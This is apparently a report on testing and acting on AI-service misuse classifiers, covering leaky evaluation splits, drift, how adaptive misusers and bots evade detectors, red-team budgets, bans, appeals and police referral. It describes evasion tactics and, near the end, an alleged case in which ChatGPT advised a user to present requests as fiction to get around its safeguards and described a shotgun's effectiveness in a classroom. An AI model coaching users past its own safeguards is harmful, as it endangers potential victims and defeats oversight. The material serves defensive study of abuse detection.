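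Tests of AI misuse classifiers are especially likely to mislead when a language model writes the misuse and real people write the ordinary conversations. A model playing a fraudster may write in complete, well-punctuated sentences, while real customers paste in error messages and type "shorter pls". A classifier could get a very high AUC from this difference in style, then miss real fraudsters, who type like other users. Corll's formula for scoring conversations may have had a similar problem, as it worked well only on attacks assembled from known phrases.

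Hays and colleagues' method is a simple way to check for this. Before training a more complex classifier, a company can train a small decision tree on only superficial features, such as message length, punctuation and time of day. If the tree separates misusers from ordinary customers almost perfectly, the test is probably too easy. Having the same model write harmless conversations on the same subjects would remove many of these clues, but a classifier that passed this harder test would still need to be tested on real misusers.

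A harsher test holds out a whole kind of content. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, grouped Reddit posts by how a trained hate speech model represented them internally. They put the groups farthest from the rest into the test set and trained new models on what remained. F1 for hateful posts fell from about 82 with a random split to mostly between 0 and 25. They designed this split to be close to the worst case, so it is a poor forecast of everyday performance, but it gives some idea of what might happen if misusers took up a kind of abuse that the training set lacked.

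### Linked accounts on both sides

Accounts run by one operator cause much the same problem as tweets by one author. The five rental-scam accounts, for example, shared cards and a device. If a company randomly assigns 80% of its accounts to training and one of the five lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in training is 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8%. The classifier can learn that anyone who advertises that apartment is a misuser. It will then recognize the test account but learn little that helps it detect the next scam, which will have other cards and an apartment in another city.

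Models that use a network can benefit from having the test accounts present during training, even without their labels. GraphSAGE combines each account's features with those of its neighbors, so if the test accounts and their links are in the network, training also fits the model to them. Researchers call this transductive testing. In inductive testing, they withhold the test accounts and all their links until training is over, which is closer to what happens when new customers arrive.

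*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) examines this using Elliptic, a collection of Bitcoin transactions used in fraud research. As far as its authors know, all earlier Elliptic studies tested models transductively. According to the paper, switching to inductive testing takes little work and changes the results a great deal.

Some of these links are legitimate evidence. If a company has banned four of the scam accounts, it should use the shared card to find the fifth. Finding an operation nobody has noticed is a different task, and the company should report the two results separately. Network patterns can also carry over to new platforms, as they did from Gab to Twitter in Das and colleagues' experiments.

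### Later months

Random splits also let a classifier train on data from after the period it is tested on. Malware researchers have measured the effect well because they have large public collections of timestamped apps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 when all three years were mixed together, but 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on 2014 and tested on the next two years.

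Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version with the same title, used 259,230 apps from five years. The score of the better of the two original detectors fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and that of a neural network fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The neural network had held up best over time in the earlier study, so the ranking of the methods also changed.

Malware comes in families of near-copies. A random split puts a few members of almost every family into the training set, but in real use a detector must keep classifying malware from families that did not exist when it was trained. Scams written with an AI assistant probably come in families too, since a swindler who finds a story that works has good reason to reuse it.

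Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- In each test period, the malicious and harmless examples must come from the same dates.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must be realistic.

If a company breaks the second rule by taking its confirmed misusers from January and its ordinary accounts from June, a classifier can separate them by which version of the assistant they used rather than by their misuse. The third rule matters because F1 depends heavily on prevalence. One detector that Pendlebury and colleagues trained on 2014 apps had an F1 of 0.45 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious, and 0.94 when 90% were.

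They also suggest averaging a score over the test months so that a classifier can't hide a late collapse behind a good start. If f₁ to f_N are the scores for N months, the "area under time" is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, this gives (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A company should also look at each month's score, since the last one is the best guide to how the classifier will perform next.

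The fall in these malware scores combines drift with adaptation, because malware writers try to avoid detection. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assumed attackers who did not know about the detector, so their result may be closer to drift alone. A detector trained on one month of jailbreak prompts from 2023 missed 0.2% of them at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions kept the misses low without new human labels. This worked because the prompts changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues warn that it fails when a completely new kind of jailbreak appears. An account classifier retrained this way could also repeat its mistakes, much like one trained on past bans. The jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the study also came from different sources, so the low error rates may make the detector look better than it is.

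AUC can fall a long way over time. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports a fraud model whose AUC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 in a later test period. If scores followed the equal-spread bell curves of the last section, that drop would cut recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% from about 39% to 5%.

A company also has to check that its features use only data from before the classifier's decision. Chaudhry and Lease collected each author's latest tweets, some of which may have come after the tweet they were judging, and they note that a real system would need earlier ones. On an AI service, this mistake could invalidate a test. An account banned in March sends no requests in April. If the company calculates every account's activity at the end of April, the classifier can learn to flag accounts that have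 gone silent, and it will get an excellent AUC but be useless in practice.

### A test protocol

These faults can occur together, so a company should correct them in order and record the score after each step.

1. **Split by person.** Put all of a person's accounts, and every weekly record of each account, on the same side. Only then copy rare examples, choose features or balance the classes, using the training side alone.
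2. **Split by cluster.** Join accounts that share cards, devices or other strong linking signals, and keep each cluster whole. Hide the test clusters and their links during training. A reseller's pool with thousands of unrelated customers may be too large for either side, and the company can test it separately.
3. **Split by source.** Leave out one source of labels at a time, such as threat investigations, outside reports or machine-written examples. Publish the result for each source, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
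4. **Split by date.** Train on accounts up to a certain day and test on each later month, with features calculated only from what the company knew when it would have had to decide. Let the labels mature before using the most recent months, since bans can come long after the abuse, as they did for the Gamergate bullies.
5. **Keep a random sample at natural prevalence.** Draw it from the test months without regard to any earlier flag, have people label it, and never use it for training or for choosing a threshold.

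If the score falls sharply at the second step, the classifier was probably recognizing known operations. A fall at the third suggests it had learned how the company finds misusers. The test set shrinks as the rules accumulate, so small differences between steps may be due to chance.

The random sample is best for measuring false positives. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, 20,000 random accounts will contain only about 20 misusers. A classifier that found ten of them could have a true recall anywhere from 27% to 73%. The same sample contains nearly 20,000 ordinary accounts, and if the classifier wrongly flagged 20 of those, the company would know that the false positive rate was between about 0.06% and 0.15%. To measure recall, the company would need a larger group of confirmed misusers from the same months, preferably found without using the classifier.

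## Whether the score survives misusers who adapt

The tests in the last section measure how well a classifier performs on people, sources and months it has not seen, but they can't show how misusers will respond once the classifier starts getting them banned.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, explain why a company can't treat misusers' adaptation as ordinary drift. Methods for handling drift account for behavior that changes over time, but not in response to the classifier. Someone who wants to avoid a ban will change whatever the classifier relies on, so its best features may be the first to fail. Fawcett, in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, similarly complained that spam research generally treated the problem as static text classification.

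### How far the figures could fall

On the invented service with 100 million accounts, misusers score 1.87 standard deviations above ordinary users on average, which gives an AUC of 0.907. If misusers start hiding some of their habits and their average drops to 1.0, the AUC falls to Φ(1.0/√2), or 0.76. The threshold for a false positive rate of 1% stays at 2.33 because ordinary users' scores haven't changed, so recall falls from 32% to 9%. If only half of the misusers adapt, the AUC and recall are halfway between the two cases.

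| Misusers who adapt | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Misusers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 32% | 32,000 | 3.1% |
| Half | 0.83 | 21% | 21,000 | 2.0% |
| All | 0.76 | 9% | 9,000 | 0.9% |

The company flags 999,000 innocent accounts in every row of the table. Adaptation would reduce the classifier's effectiveness even more at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall would fall from 11% to less than 2% if all the misusers adapted.

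Misusers' average score can also fall without any of them adapting. Suppose the company bans the 32% of misusers who score above the threshold, and no new ones arrive. The remaining 68% have an average score of 1.34, and the AUC for telling them from ordinary users is 0.86. Recall at the old threshold is zero, because every misuser above it is gone. In practice, new misusers will keep arriving, and some will be as easy to catch as the first group. But the ones who stay longest will be those who score below the threshold, and a company could easily mistake the resulting drop in scores for adaptation.

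### The misuser's choice and the company's reply

Dalvi and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game in which the spammer takes a penalty for each change to an email and earns a reward for each email that gets through. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that will get the email past the filter, and makes them only if that penalty is smaller than the reward. In one experiment, the penalty was one unit per added word and the reward was 20 units per email, so adding words was worthwhile only up to about 20 words.

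The original filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails before the spammers adapted by adding words, and all 481 afterwards. The researchers then built a filter that checks whether an email might be a disguised version of spam that the old filter would have caught. It missed only 93 and wrongly flagged none of the 2,412 legitimate emails. The new filter was less effective when spammers could replace words with synonyms instead of adding words, missing 164 emails compared with the old filter's 408.

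These conditions favored the new filter, which was built with knowledge of how hard each change was for the spammers and how they would respond. The spammers also assumed that nobody expected them to adapt. An AI company knows much less about its misusers. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies this harder case, in which changing is harder for some people than for others and the defender doesn't know how hard it is for each.

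When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and a spam filter keep responding to each other, the two never reached a stable state. Spammers added innocent-looking words until the filter stopped treating those words as innocent. The spammers then dropped them, and after a while the filter treated them as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the experiment ran.

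Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out a more general version of the game. An institution publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their own features if the benefit is greater than the cost. For a misuser whose account would otherwise be flagged, the rule is

evade if c × (s − t) < B

Let s be the account's score, t the threshold, c the cost of lowering the score by one standard deviation, and B the benefit of not being flagged. The misuser can lower the score by up to B/c standard deviations before the cost exceeds the benefit.

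Suppose B/c is 0.87 for every misuser. Those who score between 2.33 and 3.20 will lower their scores to just under 2.33, and those above 3.20 won't change theirs. Recall falls to 9%, the same as when all the misusers lowered their scores. But the AUC falls only from 0.907 to about 0.906, because the evaders still score higher than about 99% of ordinary users. A company that retested its classifier after deployment could find the AUC almost unchanged and not realize that the classifier now misses more than two-thirds of the misusers it used to catch.

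Real people are rarely this precise. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly informed, rational people would produce sudden jumps in behavior that researchers often do not observe. Misusers usually don't know the threshold, so some will change more than they need to and others won't change at all. The effect on the AUC is therefore probably between those in the two examples.

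The company could anticipate the evasion and lower its threshold by 0.87, to 1.46. Getting under the threshold would no longer be worthwhile for misusers who would naturally score above 2.33, so recall would return to 32%. However, ordinary users would not know to lower their scores, and about 7.3 million of them would be flagged, up from one million. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) finds that stricter boundaries of this kind generally help the institution but harm the people it judges.

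Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal classifier when a simple function describes how hard it is for misusers to change their accounts' features. They prove that, in general, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers classifiers that are only locally optimal. A company shouldn't expect to compute the best classifier, even if it knew how hard those changes were for every misuser.

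How often the company retrains also affects the outcome. If it retrains rarely, misusers have time to settle into their best response, and the company can choose a classifier with that response in mind. If it retrains faster than they adjust, it is always responding to them. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that these two patterns lead to different stable outcomes. For one common kind of model, both sides prefer the outcome in which the institution responds. That result concerns people who want a better score, such as loan applicants, and may not apply to scammers, whose gains are other people's losses. Still, it suggests that retraining as fast as possible isn't automatically the best policy.

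### Features that are expensive to change

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. They gave each of 15 features a cost based on how much changing it would hurt the spammer's business. Writing more words cost 0.1 per standard deviation, while gaining followers cost 1. Removing links or phone numbers also cost 1, since many spam messages earn nothing without them. The researchers call these numbers "rather arbitrary", but their classifier beat a standard one when spammers adapted only a little, and still did when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

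The same reasoning gives a rough ranking for accounts on an AI service, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Feature | What a misuser loses by changing it |
|---|---|
| Writing style, message length | Almost nothing |
| Internet address | A small fee |
| Number of requests, hours of use | Speed |
| Account age | Time, or the price of an older account |
| Device, payment card | Money and effort for each new account |
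| Verified identity | Safety, since using false documents is a crime |
| Parts of a harmful task obtained so far | The assistant's help with those parts |
| The harmful output itself | The goal |

The order depends on who the misuser is. Getting a payment card in another name may be hard for a teenager but easy for a large company, as the distillation campaigns showed. The last two features are the hardest to change, but they can be hard to interpret because a security researcher and an intruder may obtain the same exploit.

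A classifier trained on a static corpus doesn't learn how hard each signal is for misusers to change. Suppose it combines two independent signals. Writing style separates misusers from ordinary users by 1.58 standard deviations, and shared payment details separate them by 1.0. Together they separate the two groups by √(1.58² + 1.0²) = 1.87 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.907.

Misusers then learn to write like everyone else. Writing style is now useless, but the old classifier still gives it the most weight, so the AUC drops to 0.65 and recall at a 1% false positive rate drops to 4%. If the company retrains on newly labeled accounts, the classifier stops relying on style, and the AUC recovers to 0.76 and recall to 9%. Further retraining can't improve on this with these two signals. A classifier that used only payment details would have scored lower in the original test, with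 an AUC of 0.76, but its performance would not have dropped when the misusers changed their style.

### Successive generations of bots

Social media bots (automated accounts) have adapted repeatedly since about 2010. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves. The first bots had few connections and obviously automated habits. Once detectors could recognize these, bot makers responded with fuller profiles, more connections and less repetitive messages. Chao Yang and colleagues built a classifier specifically for this second wave, and at first it worked well.

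It no longer worked on the third wave of bots, which began spreading around 2016. These bots use stolen names and photographs, have many real friends, and hide a few malicious messages among many neutral ones. Cresci reports that social platforms removed 60% of older bots but only 5% of newer ones. In an experiment, hundreds of technically skilled social media users recognized older bots 91% of the time and newer ones 24% of the time.

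The bots probably improved less than these figures suggest. Most of the older accounts were fake followers, which people buy in bulk to look popular. They don't need to write anything or talk to anyone, so they are easy to recognize. The newer bots had a harder job and had to look more like real users from the start.

The cost of replacing an account also affects how much a ban achieves. In *Hunting for Spammers*, El-Mawass and Alaboodi (2015) studied spam in trending hashtags on Saudi Twitter and found that spammers could create huge numbers of accounts at negligible cost, and that older detection systems did not easily recognize the new generation. If a spammer can replace a banned account almost for free, the spammer mainly learns from each ban what to avoid next time.

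An earlier experiment, *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), gives some support to the idea that signals linking accounts last longer. The researchers ran 120 bots on Twitter for a month. Twitter caught few of the early accounts that reposted other people's tweets. It caught accounts created later more often, and the researchers guessed that it had become suspicious of so many sign-ups from one block of internet addresses. If so, the bots' shared origin was probably harder to hide than their automated posting.

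Many researchers started looking for groups of accounts that behaved alike. Cresci classified more than 230 published bot detectors and found that, in 2018, new detectors for groups outnumbered those for individual accounts for the first time. Bot operators usually need many accounts to have any influence, so it is hard for them to stop coordinating those accounts. But small, loosely coordinated groups can still escape these detectors, and people who coordinate closely, such as devoted fans, can look like bots.

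An operator might also learn to disguise a whole group. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019) used a simulation to evolve spambots that behaved more like legitimate users. Two leading detection methods had an average F1 of about 0.26 on the evolved bots, compared with 0.923 reported for ordinary ones. However, a simulation can't show whether such bots would still have made money for their owners.

More training data may not solve the problem. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) describes a test in which researchers train a classifier without one family of bots and then check whether it can find that family. A classifier trained on 1.5 million accounts from 22 classes of bots still failed to identify new classes.

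*The History of Digital Spam* (2019) notes that the arms race between spammers and detectors has brought technical progress on both sides. But Cresci points out that researchers usually start work on a new detector only after they notice a new kind of bot, so its operators are largely undisturbed until the detector is ready. Someone misusing an AI assistant could benefit from the same delay.

### Pressure tests on two AI detectors

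There is much less evidence about AI accounts. The buffer that Brown and colleagues built, described earlier, produced many more false positives when simulated misusers mixed harmful queries with harmless ones.

The researchers also measured precision with the threshold set to catch 90% of misuse. For a classifier that judged queries one at a time, precision fell from 16% when one query in ten was harmful to 0.3% when one in a thousand was. The buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19%. This looks much better, but it means that more than four in five flags were wrong. (The researchers' table calls the share of wrong flags the "FPR", so the 81% to 87% it gives for the buffer is not the share of innocent users flagged.)

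Even the buffer's steady precision may be misleading. It was still 17% when only one query in 4,000 was harmful. If those simulated misusers sent at most 400 queries each, as in the main test, fewer than one in ten would have sent any harmful query. The detector would usually have had nothing to find, so 17% may be close to the precision of flagging users at random. Precision was much the same at the other levels, so the buffer may not have been much better than random at such a high recall.

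*Magnet* reports a more encouraging result. Adding innocent sessions to an account made little difference to any of its three detectors, including one that uses a 20-message buffer. One likely reason is that the buffer selects messages that resemble known attacks, which ordinary conversations rarely do. The harmless queries in Brown and colleagues' test were easier to confuse with the harmful ones because both were about biology.

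The buffer did worse when Isak and Dressman filled the account's history with copies of messages from one attack session. They measured recall on a sample of 100 attacks.

| Copies of the session | Recall of the buffer | Recall of the capability list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Repeating a session should hardly affect the capability list, but its recall still varied by 11 points, probably because the model that fills in the list doesn't always give the same answers. Differences of about ten points may therefore be due to chance. The buffer's fall from 59% to 43% is larger and appears at the two highest levels, so it is probably real. The buffer has only 20 places, so copies could plausibly crowd out everything else.

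Neither study tested misusers with several accounts. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker keeps to one user ID and doesn't adapt, and they call payment details and device fingerprints a critical next step. In the earlier fake bank website example, the system flagged an account that had obtained three of the four parts. Two accounts with two parts each would both stay below that threshold. If a shared card linked the accounts, the company could combine their rows and see all four parts. The better the company can link accounts, the harder the list is to evade.

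### What evasion costs the misuser

Contrary to the theory's assumption, many misusers either don't know they are being scored or don't care enough to respond. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker, suspected of belonging to the data-theft group ShinyHunters, who left a server address and several access tokens exposed while running a large credential-harvesting operation. If a hacker who steals credentials leaves their own exposed, an ordinary scammer may not think much about an account classifier either. But published cases only include people who got caught, so they make misusers as a whole look more careless than they are.

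Misusers also can't see their scores, whereas Hardt and colleagues assume the institution publishes its classifier. Secrecy probably helps an AI company, but they argue it is not a robust solution, since information can leak and outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions. A misuser with thousands of accounts can do this by comparing the accounts that were banned with those that weren't, while a misuser with only one account learns very little from a ban.

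Adapting can set misusers back even when they know what to change. Suppose a scammer sends 300 messages a day, and the classifier relies heavily on volume. He cuts back to 100, and the classifier stops flagging him. Recall and AUC fall, but his victims receive a third as many messages. He can get back to 300 by opening two more accounts, but he has to pay for them, and the company may link all three through a shared card or device.

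Brown and colleagues make a similar argument about people who switch accounts to escape a detector. Each new account requires some combination of setup time, payment details and verification, and the switching may look unusual. They suggest that companies could make switching harder with stronger identity or payment checks.

AI is also making evasion easier. Anthropic found a hacking group, which it links to Russian espionage, using AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. But the group was hiding from its victims' security software, and Anthropic still detected it because it was using Anthropic's model. An operation that depends on an assistant at every step gives the provider a lot of evidence, even if it can easily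 disguise its writing style.

A detector that misusers can evade may still be worth having if they have to give up enough to evade it. The AUC doesn't measure how much they give up, so the company needs to find that out another way.

### How to measure survival

The easiest test is to hold out whole campaigns, as bot researchers do with families of bots. A company trains the classifier without any account from, say, its rental-scam investigations, then tests it on those accounts. Cresci recommends testing both on unfamiliar types of bot and on later versions of familiar ones. The second test is especially informative when an operator returns after a ban and the company can identify the new accounts by other means, because it can then compare the operator's scores before and after the ban. A drop in the average from 1.87 to 1.0, for example, would be a direct measure of adaptation.

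A returning operator can only reveal tactics that people have already used. To anticipate new ones, a company can hire a red team, people who try to defeat its safeguards so that it can fix them. The result means little unless the company states the team's budget, including money, time, number of accounts, knowledge of the classifier, and how many bans the team can learn from. Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammers a budget of about 20 words, and Hardt and colleagues tested their classifier at several levels of gaming. A company could similarly report recall at several budgets, along with how much of the harmful task the team completed. The invented results below show how such a report might look.

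| Budget per account | Accounts flagged | Share of the task completed | Share completed without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 100% | 68% |
| $50 and one day | 21% | 80% | 63% |
| $500 and one month | 9% | 30% | 27% |

The last column multiplies the share of accounts that escaped by the share of the task they completed. The best-funded team spent $500 and a month on each account and got less than half as much undetected work done as the team that spent nothing, even though the classifier's recall against it was poor. The company would have good reason to worry if the accounts in the last row had completed 95% of the task. The team should have access to current AI models, since real misusers do.

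The company should track recall after each wave of bans. It needs misusers identified without the classifier, for example through outside tips or random samples. With 100 such misusers before a wave and 100 after, a fall in recall from 32% to 9% would be clear. A fall to 21% could easily be chance, so the company would have to combine several waves or find more cases.

Keeping an unchanged copy of the classifier running in the background would help explain any fall. If ordinary users' scores have also shifted, drift is at least part of the cause. If only misusers' scores have fallen, the company should compare misusers' accounts opened after the wave with the older ones that survived it. The survivors will score lower even if they haven't adapted, because the bans removed everyone above the threshold. New accounts haven't been through that selection, so if they also score lower than new accounts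 did before the wave, misusers are probably adapting.

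## Acting on a flag: review, restriction, appeal and referral to police

Even a classifier that still works after misusers adapt to it will flag many innocent people, so a company needs responses milder than a ban. It also needs to be able to refer a user to the police, because closing the account of someone who is planning a murder doesn't prevent the murder. The table lists eight responses, roughly from mildest to most severe. The evidence suggested for each is a judgment, not any company's policy.

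| Response | What an innocent person loses | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Some privacy | A high score |
| Refusing some requests | Time | A high score and a request that could do harm |
| Warning | Peace of mind | Several messages that appear to break a rule |
| Limited features | Part of a tool they rely on | A suspicious pattern across conversations |
| Identity check | Control over an ID document and perhaps a photo | Signs of resale or mass registration |
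| Suspension | The whole tool, for hours or days | Strong signs of serious harm in progress |
| Ban | The tool, and perhaps saved work and money | A reviewer's finding of a serious or repeated breach |
| Referral to police | Possibly a visit from armed officers | A reviewer's finding that someone may soon get hurt |

A company can automatically start monitoring an account or refusing some requests, since a mistake does the customer little harm. A warning may be enough for a careless user. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, it bases warnings on violations across the entire account, so a single odd request shouldn't lead to one. But a reseller with 5,000 accounts would probably respond to a warning by opening new ones.

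A company should suspend an account before reviewing it when waiting would allow serious harm. If someone's AI agent is copying patient records out of a hospital's network, the company should suspend the account at once and have a person review it within hours. The company can usually wait for that review before banning the account. Mass registration is an exception. If one program opened 5,000 accounts overnight with stolen cards, the company could close them all automatically and few innocent people would be harmed.

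Whether to refer a user to police depends more on how bad the harm could be than on how sure the company is, so referral isn't simply the last step in the list. A 5% chance that someone is about to attack a school may justify calling the police, but the same chance that a customer is writing fake product reviews barely justifies a warning. A dangerous person may not have asked for anything forbidden. For example, someone could mention a plan to hurt a former partner while getting help with a cover letter.

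### What a reviewer needs to see

Chatzakou and colleagues recommended that a human-monitored system take over after their classifier, and their results support this. If Twitter had automatically suspended every account that their model labeled a bully, nearly half of the suspended users would have been people whom the crowd workers had not labeled bullies. A person reading the replies might also notice context that the model's features leave out, such as that two users are friends who insult each other for fun.

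Review helps only if the reviewer can see the original messages behind the score, along with the assistant's answers and refusals. The reviewer also needs a random sample of the person's other conversations, because almost anyone would look bad if judged only by their 30 most alarming messages. If the flag depends on links to other accounts, the reviewer should see what the accounts share and how many unrelated customers also share it. It is best to show the score only after the reviewer has formed an opinion, and to show it as a probability corrected for how rare misuse is.

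Some of the evidence won't be in the account, such as whether a client has agreed to a security test, so the company could ask the customer before banning them. A criminal can lie, but an honest customer may have a contract, a receipt or a public blog post that settles the matter in minutes.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures can tell us

For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. So 3.6% of bans led to an appeal, 3.3% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed 0.12% of bans. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2024 and its latest ones.

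| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

None of these percentages is a false positive rate, and readers can't calculate one because Anthropic doesn't publish how many ordinary accounts it has or how many of them it wrongly acted against.

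Suppose a company has a million ordinary customers and bans 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to innocent people. Thirty of those 100 people appeal and 15 win. Twenty misusers also appeal, and all lose. The company's published figures would show that 5% of bans led to an appeal, 30% of appeals succeeded and 1.5% of bans were reversed. But 10% of the bans were wrong, and the false positive rate was 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

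The reversal rate would equal the share of wrong bans only if every innocent person appealed and the company judged every appeal correctly. Many innocent people probably don't appeal, especially if they can use another company's assistant, and some misusers will win their appeals with a convincing false story. The periods also don't match exactly, since Anthropic may decide in July on an appeal filed in June. And because the bans include people who signed up from unsupported regions, a successful appeal may mean only that someone proved where they live.

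The rise in the appeal success rate from 3.3% to 10.6% is still worth explaining. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or about 230 a day. At the earlier rate, it would have overturned about 13,000. Its systems may have made more mistakes as bans rose nearly eightfold, or its reviewers may have become more careful or more generous. Anthropic could settle the question by having reviewers recheck a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publishing the share that were wrong.

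### Disputed suspensions at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes less about this. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans or appeals. The company also reports enforcement data for Europe under the EU's Digital Services Act, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the suspension category includes warnings, so the data don't show how many people lost access. Outsiders mostly have to rely on individual incidents.

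OpenAI confirmed one of these on June 5, 2026, when it announced that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended," according to the copy of its status updates in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). It marked the problem as resolved less than three hours after it started investigating, and said it was also dealing with the effects on subscriptions and credits. It did not say how many accounts were affected or what caused the problem, which may have had nothing to do with an abuse classifier.

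In October, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained of warnings or bans for "cyber abuse." The first reports of bans date from October 12, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). Reverse engineering means taking apart a product or program to learn how it works. Security researchers do it to check what a device sends to its manufacturer, but criminals also use it to find flaws to exploit.

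The best-documented case involves a security researcher who posts as @log4j. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026, in Chinese) describes it. He reported on October 23 that OpenAI had banned him for cyber abuse and that he had lost about $500 in credit. He insisted that he had analyzed only his own devices and had never used OpenAI's models to write exploits. Two days before the ban, he had published his analysis of a 2025 Samsung television, which may have set off the flag, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

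On October 26, an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that such blocks were mostly accidental because the line was hard to draw. He added that Codex had never prohibited reverse engineering and that the company was working on a fix. On November 3, the researcher posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologized for deactivating his account by mistake and restored it. The email did not mention reverse engineering. Roon's remark is good evidence that OpenAI was making such mistakes, but the evidence for the apology is the researcher's own screenshot.

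A wrong ban like this one also harms safety. VPNLab.io reports that some researchers who study their own devices are moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without a company monitoring the conversations. If honest researchers leave, the provider also loses the accounts it needs to train a classifier to recognize legitimate security work.

The most recent complaints are also the least certain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes user reports, which it calls unverified, that OpenAI closed $200-a-month Pro subscriptions, shared team accounts and free developer accounts on November 7. Some of the closures may have been justified, since OpenAI tells customers not to share an account.

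Some of these users also reported losing their saved chats and the assistant's stored memories of them. A company can avoid much of this harm even when a ban is right. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their account, although it may restrict what they can export depending on what they did.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to alert Canadian law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to police. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution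 (2026) reported that the company's threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and OpenAI had found no credible or imminent planning.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and an educator at a secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack. After her name became public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

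OpenAI had found the account, and a person had read it, eight months before the attack. A classifier with a higher AUC would not have changed the decision that followed. Better signals for linking accounts might have revealed the second account and perhaps given the reviewers another chance to reconsider.

It is much harder to say whether a report to the police would have saved anyone. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. But local police already knew of other worrying behavior, according to Mother Jones (2026), and a report about violent chats might not have led them to act differently. An inquest will examine the part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and survivors filed 30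 more around the start of September, The New York Times (2026) reported. The plaintiffs argue that the company should have notified the police when it closed the account.

The assistant's answers may also matter. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to present her requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press (2026) describes these conversations as alleged in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*. If the report is accurate, it is another reason to show reviewers both sides of a conversation, since a request labeled as fiction can look quite different when read with the answer.

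### A lower threshold for calling the police

OpenAI changed its criteria for referring accounts to the police, and had started some of this work several months before its letter to the Canadian government in late February. In the letter, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. The criteria also allow for people who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's account to the police if it discovered the account today.

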